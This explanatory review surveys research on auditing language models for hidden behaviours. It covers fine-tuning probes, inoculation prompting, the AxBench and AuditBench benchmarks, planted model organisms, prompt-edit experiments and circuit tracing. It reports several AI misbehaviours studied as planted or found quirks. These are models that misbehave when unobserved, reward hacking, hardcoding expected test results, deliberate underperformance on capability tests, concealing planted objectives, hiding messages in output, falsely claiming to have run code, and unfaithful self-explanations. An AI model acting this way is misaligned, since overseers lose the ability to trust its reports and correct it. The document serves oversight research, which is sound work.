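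### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden behaviour

A model may also have a behaviour that appears only in situations an auditor does not think to try. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for such behaviours by measuring how easily a model learns them. They fine-tune it on open examples of the behaviour, but let training change only a small random share *p* of the trainable weights, and calculate

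recovered elicitability = behaviour score after training share p / score after training all of them

A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need fewer weights to start showing it everywhere.

Researchers made five versions of Qwen3 8B that misbehaved only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One left out obvious safety warnings, and another endorsed faulty reasoning. Each had a matching control without the hidden behaviour. Ten prompt-based attacks brought out the behaviour about equally often in both groups. Training 5% of the weights separated every model from its control. If the share was too small, neither model learned anything, and if it was too large, both learned the behaviour, so the difference disappeared.

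The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B sometimes expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Getting it to do so openly required training a smaller share of its weights than in two models of similar size that lack this tendency. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. With 5% of the weights trained, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for this behaviour, compared with 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

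The Qwen comparison has another possible explanation. Developers train models not to recommend hard drugs, and this earlier training may be why the model learned that behaviour slowly, whether or not it was hidden somewhere. The five matched pairs are better evidence because both models in a pair learn the same behaviour from the same examples.

In the Qwen case, a large automated search had already discovered the behaviour by finding prompts that led the model to invent results. Kane and colleagues' method requires examples of a behaviour, so an auditor has to suspect the behaviour first, and the method does not reveal which situations trigger it. They have not measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

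### What a failed prompt shows

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between showing an ability and possessing it. A model shows an ability if it does the task well with the prompt at hand. It possesses the ability if it would do the task well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the ability itself. Under this definition, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

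One success is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, provided that luck and the prompt's contents cannot explain it. A failure shows only that one prompt did not work. Let *q* be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and *m* the probability that a set of prompts would miss it if it were there. If models without the ability always fail, then

p(ability present | every prompt failed) = q × m / (q × m + 1 − q)

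If a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and a set of prompts fails to reveal it, the chance that the ability is present falls to 33% when the prompts miss half of all hidden abilities, and to about 5% when they miss 5%. A hundred rewordings of one idea may barely reduce the miss rate, since they are likely to fail together. Researchers can measure a method's miss rate on locked models, which are trained to hide an ability, because they know the ability is there. That rate applies to ordinary models only if the artificial locks resemble whatever hides abilities in them.

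Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness, because a success may mean that training taught the ability rather than revealed it. The amount of training data helps distinguish the two, since a hundred thousand worked solutions might teach a model to program but one plausibly cannot. A failure to learn is also inconclusive, as the reinforcement learning results on mathematics showed.

### Prompts used during training

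A prompt can also affect how training changes the weights. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction to use capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

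Their explanation is that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so training has little reason to change the model's general habits. In a simplified choice between two languages, the push that training gives to the score for Spanish is proportional to

1 − p(Spanish | prompt)

Training's push toward Spanish is 0.99 if the model would otherwise write Spanish 1% of the time, but only 0.01 if the instruction has already raised that probability to 99%. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn them from training.

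Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching an open Qwen model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these invented associations inoculated the model only after the model had learned it. This is good evidence that a prompt inoculates through what it leads the model to expect.

The main practical use is reducing emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this spread on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention any fault had no such effect on the insecure-code models.

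The right prompt may still bring out the unwanted behaviour. Some of Tan and colleagues' inoculated models became broadly misaligned again when told "You write insecure code", although that sentence had not appeared in training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used an inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning in which models could exploit a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking). Two models did so nearly 100% of the time with the prompt and almost never without it. The method succeeds for users who never type anything similar, but the models had still learned the behaviour thoroughly.

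Later work has narrowed the claims. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites one study that found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and another that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, whatever its meaning. Tan and colleagues' control prompt suggests that meaning also matters, at least for insecure code. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes mixing in clean examples to limit two side effects: too many prompts can bring the unwanted trait back, and the model can lose traits its developers wanted. Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation in training Claude models, including Opus 4.6.

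### How far training carries over

Training that makes a model behave well only in situations like its training examples achieves little that a prompt could not. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, compared several kinds of training on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

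So the most obvious training data generalised worst. A model can learn to handle a familiar kind of test without learning the reasons that apply elsewhere, and a developer who looked only at the score would not notice.

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not always work either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that it did not inoculate models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

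Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results. They found that some training carries over well, but their direct training failed in the way Lindsey describes. Their best result comes from older models and one test of fictional dilemmas, so it does not show that advice training would work as well on current models or in real use.

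## Prompting compared with tools that read or change internals

Two benchmarks compare prompting with tools that read or change a model's activations. AxBench tests them on making a model bring up a chosen concept and on recognising the concept in a text. AuditBench tests them on finding a behaviour that researchers planted in a model. If studying a model's internals gives deeper knowledge than prompting, as critics of prompt research hold, one might expect these tools to do better than prompting.

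### Directions in the activations

Many interpretability tools treat a concept as a direction in a model's activations. Suppose researchers have some texts about baseball and some about other things, and let **h** be the model's activation vector at one position in one layer. The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference in means:

w = average h on texts with the concept − average h on texts without it

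To detect baseball in a new text, researchers calculate **h** · **w**. To steer the model towards baseball, they replace **h** with **h** + α**w**, where α sets the strength. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), their difference **w** is (2, 0). A text with **h** = (2.5, 4) then scores 5, and one with **h** = (0.5, 4) scores 1. With α = 1, steering changes (0.5, 4) to (2.5, 4), so the later layers receive the same values as for the text that scored 5.

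This method works only for a concept that someone has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once, without labelled texts. It is a small network that turns **h** into a long list of features **z**, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild **h** from that list:

z = f(h W₁ + b₁)

ĥ = z W₂ + b₂

The function *f* sets small values to zero, and training adjusts the two matrices and the constants to minimise

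‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The list is much longer than **h**, with 131,000 features in some versions for Google's Gemma 2, but only a few features can be active at a time without a penalty. Researchers hope each feature will represent something people can recognise, such as error messages in code. A language model then usually labels each feature. To steer with a feature, researchers add its row of W₂ to the activations or hold the feature at a chosen value.

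### Making Gemma talk about a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these tools with prompting and fine-tuning on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each test used 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, the training data included 72 responses containing it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary Gemma responses without it.

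In the steering test, Gemma received an everyday instruction, and each method had to work the concept into the answer. For prompting, another language model wrote a request to include the concept, which went in front of the instruction. A judge model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

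If any rating is zero, the score is zero. An answer that is all about baseball and perfectly fluent but doesn't address the user's question gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5.

The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
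|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns edits to the activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both jobs) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
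| Linear probe (a trained classifier) | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting ranked first in the steering comparison because of its results on the larger model. On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT both scored about 0.71. On the larger one, prompting scored 1.07, still far from the maximum of 2, and LoReFT scored 0.77, while most other methods gained little or nothing from the extra size. LoReFT, which came second, also works on activations, so the result counts against the steering methods that interpretability researchers favoured, especially sparse autoencoders, but not against every method that touches a model's internals.

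Three methods that used activations beat prompting at detection, but only by about 0.01. "Prompting" here meant asking the judge model to rate the text from 0 to 2, so the test did not measure what Gemma itself could report. Such a coarse rating also produces ties, which lower this kind of score. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so vocabulary alone was enough to solve most of the test. Gemma's activations evidently carry information about the concepts, but a reader could have got nearly all of it from the text.

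Methods that detected a concept well were not necessarily good at making the model produce it. The linear probe was almost the best at detection but one of the worst at steering. Using labelled texts to choose autoencoder features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A direction can track a concept without being one that the model uses to write about it.

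### Better labels for the same features

Wu and colleagues warned that the poor showing of sparse autoencoders was partly due to the labels, which often described individual tokens rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed this up with posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. Their procedure is as follows:

1. For each feature and each post, calculate the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Count the feature as present if the share exceeds a threshold.
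2. Compare the posts where the feature is present with the posts that have a given tag. A good match is active on most posts with the tag and few without it.
3. Drop tags that occur fewer than 50 times, and features that seem to have little effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They also chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features then steered the nine-billion-parameter Gemma about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and far better than the autoencoder features tested there. According to the paper's full title, sparse autoencoders "can" outperform simple baselines, but prompting remained ahead.

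Even the tie with LoRA is uncertain. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on those concepts, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a long technical label. LoRA might have scored higher on the tags for the same reason, but nobody tested it on them.

Steered answers contained the concept almost as reliably as prompted ones, so most of the remaining gap must lie in fluency and in following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" for this reason. They add that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers trained Gemma to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the purpose. Prompting makes sense for someone who wants a poem about baseball, because it takes advantage of that training. But someone who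 wants to know what a feature represents learns more by turning it up and seeing baseball appear, because this gives causal evidence about the feature that no prompt provides.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AxBench specified which concept to look for, but an auditor usually doesn't know this in advance. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, producing 56 models. Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one behaviour is favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, but only in policy discussions. Another is hiding messages about AI welfare in the output when the task appears to be writing synthetic data.

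The team planted each behaviour in two ways. For half of the models, they fine-tuned Llama on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other half, they used 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which researchers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

The models then confessed too readily. Those trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%, although their training had only shown the behaviour and never described it. So the team used automated attacks to extract confessions, rewrote the answers to remove them, and trained the models on the edited versions. A stronger form of this training also trained the models not to give the original confessions.

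Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, served as the investigator. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten correct. Ten guesses are generous, but every tool was allowed the same number. Each tool had 16 runs per model, for a total of 896.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using plain chat, which let it send messages and set instructions. Three tools gave the agent unusual ways to prompt the model. Each also had a version in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them all and returned the results.

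| Tool | What it adds to plain chat | Agent writes the inputs | Second model writes many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The first words of the model's reply | about 35% | 51.6% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's message instead of a reply | about 35% | 53.2% |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text, with no chat format | about 35% | 58.0% |

Unusual ways of prompting were therefore no help until the inputs were also numerous and varied.

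Five other tools used activations. Two steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards the state it is in when its reply opens with the start of a confession. A sparse autoencoder supplied a filtered list of the features active on 50 fixed prompts. The "logit lens" converted activations from a middle layer into the tokens they already favoured. An "activation oracle", a language model trained to describe activations in words, was applied to each token.

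On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, these five tools averaged 46.9%, versus 40.2% for plain chat. On models with the tougher training, they scored 3 to 4 points below plain chat. Honesty steering hurt performance in every setting, with an overall success rate of 22.3%.

The leading prompting tools also succeeded mainly on the easier models. Text completion with many inputs found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Because all four groups are the same size, its average on the two groups trained on conversations works out to about 31%. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the tougher concealment training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

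Text completion has a special advantage on models trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4's secret, because a model given the start of a document may write another such report. An auditor could not count on an ordinary model having been trained on so much text about its own faults.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that their training data had an unintended effect on the models. In the data for the tougher training, about 11% of examples contained a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, so the models sometimes carried on by inventing the user's next message. The team corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated all the experiments. The success rates given here come from the corrected version.

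### One behaviour that features revealed and one that they missed

One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the user brings up specific legislation. In the model trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The active features included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it noticed that the model objected to regulation of AI but not of other fields.

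The internal tool worked here as it is supposed to. It narrowed an enormous space of possible questions to one subject, and prompting then confirmed the suspicion. Other methods also led to the answer. The activation oracle did so in 14 runs, and prefilling and text completion with many inputs did so in 15 each.

Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Plain chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. Using user sampling with many inputs, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the milder concealment training. When asked to write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as researchers from several AI companies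 and compared the replies.

A likely reason the autoencoder failed is that it read activations from 50 generic prompts. If nobody in those prompts claims to work at Anthropic, the features connected with the trigger may never become active, and the failure would then be due to the choice of prompts rather than to reading activations.

The same problem affects the whole comparison. The best prompting tools produced up to 100 new inputs at a time and accepted hints from the agent about what to try. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle each returned one fixed analysis, which the agent could not redirect. AuditBench therefore compared broad searches of a model's outputs with narrow readings of its activations. Running the autoencoder on the inputs the second model wrote would separate the value of internal access from the value of varied inputs.

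### Why good evidence often failed to help

Before the full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained clues to the planted behaviour. It often did, yet the agent with that tool did no better. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes, which affected both prompting and internal tools.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When it had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would have chosen anyway. The versions that handed this work to a second model mostly avoided the problem, which is a large part of why they did so well.

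**False leads.** A model steered towards honesty often admits to faults it does not have, and the agent then spends its time investigating them. Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations based on preset scenarios, many of them about sabotage, caused a similar problem. An agent with summaries of Petri's conversations asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with plain chat, and in half of these runs it used its questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It detected a model that defers to users when they are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with plain chat, but it detected excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Its overall success rate was 30.9%.

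The agent sometimes had strong clues but failed to reach the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which are very close to this behavior, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on, and the agent attributed this to flattery.

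A better investigator or a better tool might therefore change the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a version that applied the vector differently and computed it from new pairs of honest and dishonest examples. On the two groups of models trained on documents, the new version had a success rate of 83% to 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original steering tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The best prompting tool did about as well on the same groups. Both versions of steering had the same access to the model, so the design of the tool accounts for the difference. The experiment left out the models trained on conversations, on which most methods perform poorly.

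### Audits in which more access mattered

Internal tools looked more useful in an earlier audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from the automatic scorers that developers use in reinforcement learning, including by exploiting the scorers' mistakes, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders.

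Anthropic later had an AI agent play the same game. One agent working alone succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were "key to winning". In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. The developers had used this game while building the agent, so the success rates may overstate its ability.

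AuditBench has no tool for searching training data, which may explain part of the contrast. Such a search needs access that outsiders seldom have, but it can reveal a cause that neither prompts nor activations reveal directly. The hidden objective was also of a different kind, because it produced many seemingly unrelated oddities and the teams had to work out what connected them.

In another auditing game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues say that black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

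Outputs are limited as evidence, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) when they compared models before and after fine-tuning. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and looked for systematic differences in two ways. In one, a language model read the answers and described the differences. In the other, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder processed the answers, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often in one model's answers. The two methods were about equally accurate. Both detected that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, which the language model described as a preference for organised information and the autoencoder method as more pipe and hyphen characters.

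Both methods also showed that one fine-tuned model gave dangerous financial advice, but neither showed that another had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in its answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. Their autoencoder could not, since it only processed text the model had already written. More varied prompts might have exposed the assumption, but someone would have had to think of the right kind.

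### How much depends on the planting

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a natural behaviour might be more spread out. This would give internal tools an unfair advantage in tests on planted behaviours, just as training on documents gives text completion an unfair advantage.

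In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a quirk matters in "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior. They used two open models with about a billion weights each and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk by seven training methods and adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with four tools that read or change activations.

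Success at finding the quirks varied widely between models that behaved alike. The most realistic training method, which built the quirk into the data for a model's original preference tuning, usually produced quirks that were among the hardest to find. But no ranking of the training methods held for all three quirks. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation between methods is unlikely to be due to chance differences between training runs.

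The largest drop came when a second model learned the quirk only from the first model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the models that learned from their answers. One explanation is that the documents and conversations used to plant the quirk have an unnatural style that leaves its own trace in the activations. A model that learns from another's ordinary answers would pick up the quirk without the style. If so, some earlier interpretability successes came from recognising odd training data.

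The tools also did best when they could compare a model with a version from before the quirk was added, which auditors of a real system often don't have. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a tool should not be judged only on models made in one way. AuditBench's results support this, since a tool that more than doubles the success rate on one of its four groups of models can have no effect on another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation between how realistic a planted behaviour is and how auditable it is, but does not show that realism causes the difference.

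This doesn't show that prompting would do better on realistic models. As a check, Szablewski and colleagues had a language model read samples of their models' ordinary answers, and for most of the models it found almost nothing either. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. In their test on natural behaviours, tools that read activations gave no benefit over reading the conversation.

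### Winning a contest and explaining a model

Both benchmarks test for outputs that prompting is well suited to produce, so its results on them don't show that it is the deeper method. AxBench scores the text that a model writes, and AuditBench accepts a sentence about what the model does. Prompting would have failed a task that required identifying which layer first represents the user's employer.

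In 15 of 16 runs auditing the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, the agent could state the rule that users who work at Anthropic get positive feedback. This is a good input explanation because it predicts replies to users the agent had not yet impersonated. It does not identify the components that recognise the employer, how they alter the feedback, or the training data responsible. The builders know which data caused the behaviour only because they wrote that data themselves. An auditor who found the same behaviour in a commercial model would still have to find out where it came from.

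Prompting's better performance at steering leaves a similar gap. Asking Gemma to mention baseball works because its developers trained it to follow instructions, but the request doesn't show how the model carries them out. Finding a feature that makes the model talk about baseball begins to explain this, though that explanation may not hold up. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose which, according to its title, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two researchers could therefore divide up the same activations differently, a problem similar to getting different results from two wordings of a prompt.

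Critics of prompting also have reason to take the contests seriously, because they hold that understanding a model partly means predicting what it will do in new conditions. A list of features that points to competitive programming should have led the investigating agent to predict cheating on programming problems, but in AuditBench it did not. The agent may be to blame, but knowledge that an investigator cannot turn into a correct prediction does not yet meet the critics' own standard.

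## Explaining why a model gave a particular answer

In AuditBench, investigators had to discover what a model tends to do. Users more often want to know why a model gave a particular answer, especially a wrong one. They can edit the prompt and see whether the answer changes, examine the model's activations, or ask the model. Researchers have tried all three on everyday mistakes and on one serious incident, and the explanations do not always match.

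### Renaming two parameters

A user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` produces a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and `Math.floor` rounds down. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first part is therefore a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually wrote that the result would be from 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, it did so in 1 of 30. In the notation for prompt experiments,

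effect of renaming = 1/30 − 26/30 ≈ −83 percentage points

The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. This suggests that the error depends on what the names mean, not on some quirk of the tokens "max" and "min".

Renaming the parameters is a counterfactual prompt edit, a change to one part of a prompt that shows whether a behaviour depends on that part. The case came from an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works as follows:

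1. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for surprising behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that someone could answer from a single response, such as whether the response misstates the range.
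3. Have the stronger model propose causes and test them by editing the prompt. Collect 30 new responses to each edited prompt, and have another model answer the same yes-or-no question about every response.
4. Have a judge model rate how well the experiments support the final explanation, and discard the explanations with weak support.

Because the question stays fixed after step 2, the investigator cannot redefine the behaviour to suit the results, which removes one opportunity for prompt-hacking.

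The causes CHIVE finds vary widely. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Another model replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript, so the cause seems to be a habit connected with MATLAB.

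The renaming experiment shows that, for this script and this model, most of the errors depended on the names. A programmer who knows this can choose neutral names or check Gemma's arithmetic whenever the names suggest a range. But Karvonen and colleagues themselves describe this as only an input explanation. It doesn't show whether Gemma worked out the correct range and then overrode it or never did the arithmetic, because renaming the parameters could stop the error in either case.

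JavaScript programmers often write this function with `(max - min)` in place of `max`. With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2, that version returns values from 2 to 9, exactly the range that Gemma gave. Gemma may have seen the common version so often in training that it describes that version even when the code is different. To test this, researchers would have to train models on text with more or fewer such functions, and nobody has done so.

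Prompt edits also explain some behaviours better than others. If a small change to a prompt makes a model call a character Anna instead of Sarah, the change had an effect but explains little. Karvonen and colleagues therefore removed vague or unstable cases from their main dataset, along with edits that changed several things at once. They also had an agent redo each edit from a short description, and about one in ten effects did not reappear. They found fewer usable cases with more capable models, because fewer of those models' surprising behaviours had a concrete cause.

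They count only the measured effects of the edits as data, and don't treat the written explanations as established facts, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

### What reading the activations added

A good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict when it will occur. Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a test by giving Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation, a behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt. Opus estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers already knew each edit's effect from CHIVE, and they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

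Leaving out the middle was sensible because 30 responses give a rough measurement. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the standard error of the difference between two such rates is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points. An apparent change of 15 points could easily be chance, while a change of 50 almost certainly is not.

In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which is a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Investigators used the first two kinds of tool in AuditBench. Opus could consult its tool up to five times before answering.

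None of the tools improved its predictions, whether the target was Gemma or Qwen3 8B. The researchers scored the predictions as in AxBench's detection test, where guessing gives 0.5. Across the settings they tried on Gemma, the tools changed this score by −0.012 to +0.004, and chance could explain every change. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. Claude Fable 5 then spent a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings but found no version that helped.

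Opus took the tools' output into account. The output sometimes gave it useful information, such as that the model had memorised something, but about as often it missed the relevant fact or misled Opus. It nearly always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. Among edits that had an effect, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. For the animation script, a tool might report that Gemma represents parameter names and a numerical range, but Opus can already see both in the conversation.

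This may also be why the same kinds of tools do better on planted behaviours. A model that researchers have trained to keep a secret word may represent that word even when nobody has mentioned it, which is an obvious clue. The cause of a mistake that nobody trained into the model is usually already in the prompt, among many other things that had no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need to study the weights or trace whole circuits. Alternatively, the information may be there, but today's tools may not extract it, or the predicting model may not use those tools well. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

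It also excluded some of the best internal methods. Opus could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The rule is fair for this contest, but it excludes steering and the activation swaps that revealed the translation heads and the circuit for learning from examples. The result is therefore evidence against three ways of reading activations, but it is little evidence about methods that change them.

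Some interpretability researchers argue that reading activations is mainly a way to generate hypotheses that other experiments can test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had supplied the hypothesis. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers described only the behaviour to two Claude models whose training data predated the publication and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

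Other people would have come up with the ideas the tool produced. A list of three plausible causes is not an explanation until someone finds out which one is right. When the causes differ only in what happens inside the model, editing the prompt may not be enough to do that.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. It might have memorised the answer, or it might use the method children learn at school or some other method. All of these would give 95, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

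Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) follows an addition problem through a model's features and the connections between them, and reports two paths that work at the same time. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. For example, if the first path narrows the sum to between 90 and 99, and the second uses 6 + 9 = 15 to determine that it ends in 5, only 95 fits both.

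When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but they found that the model had done something else. They suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum directly. This is plausible, though they did not test it by retraining.

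This would have been hard to show with a prompt experiment. Changing 59 to 58 changes the answer to 94 whichever correct method the model uses. Patterns in a model's mistakes might provide some evidence, since an error in the rough path could leave the last digit right and the tens digit wrong, but failing to carry the 1 would produce the same kind of error.

The addition study tested something different from CHIVE, where the activation tools failed, so the two results need not conflict. Anthropic's researchers traced how features lead to other features, instead of listing which ones were active, and in other cases they changed features to check their account. For instance, Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line, but they found that it represented "rabbit"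 before starting the line. When they suppressed that representation, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Both guesses about when the model picks its rhyme were reasonable, and the researchers could not have told which was right from the finished poem.

Anthropic acknowledged that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it showed could be an artefact of the tools. Understanding one circuit took a few hours of human work for a prompt of only tens of words. By contrast, CHIVE can investigate a behaviour like the one in Gemma's 50-line animation script for a dollar or two.

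### Asking the model

Asking the model takes even less effort, and its answer may cover things the other two methods miss, but it is hard to know whether to believe it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what really produced the answer. A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and a sensible, correct explanation can be unfaithful, as Claude's account of its addition was.

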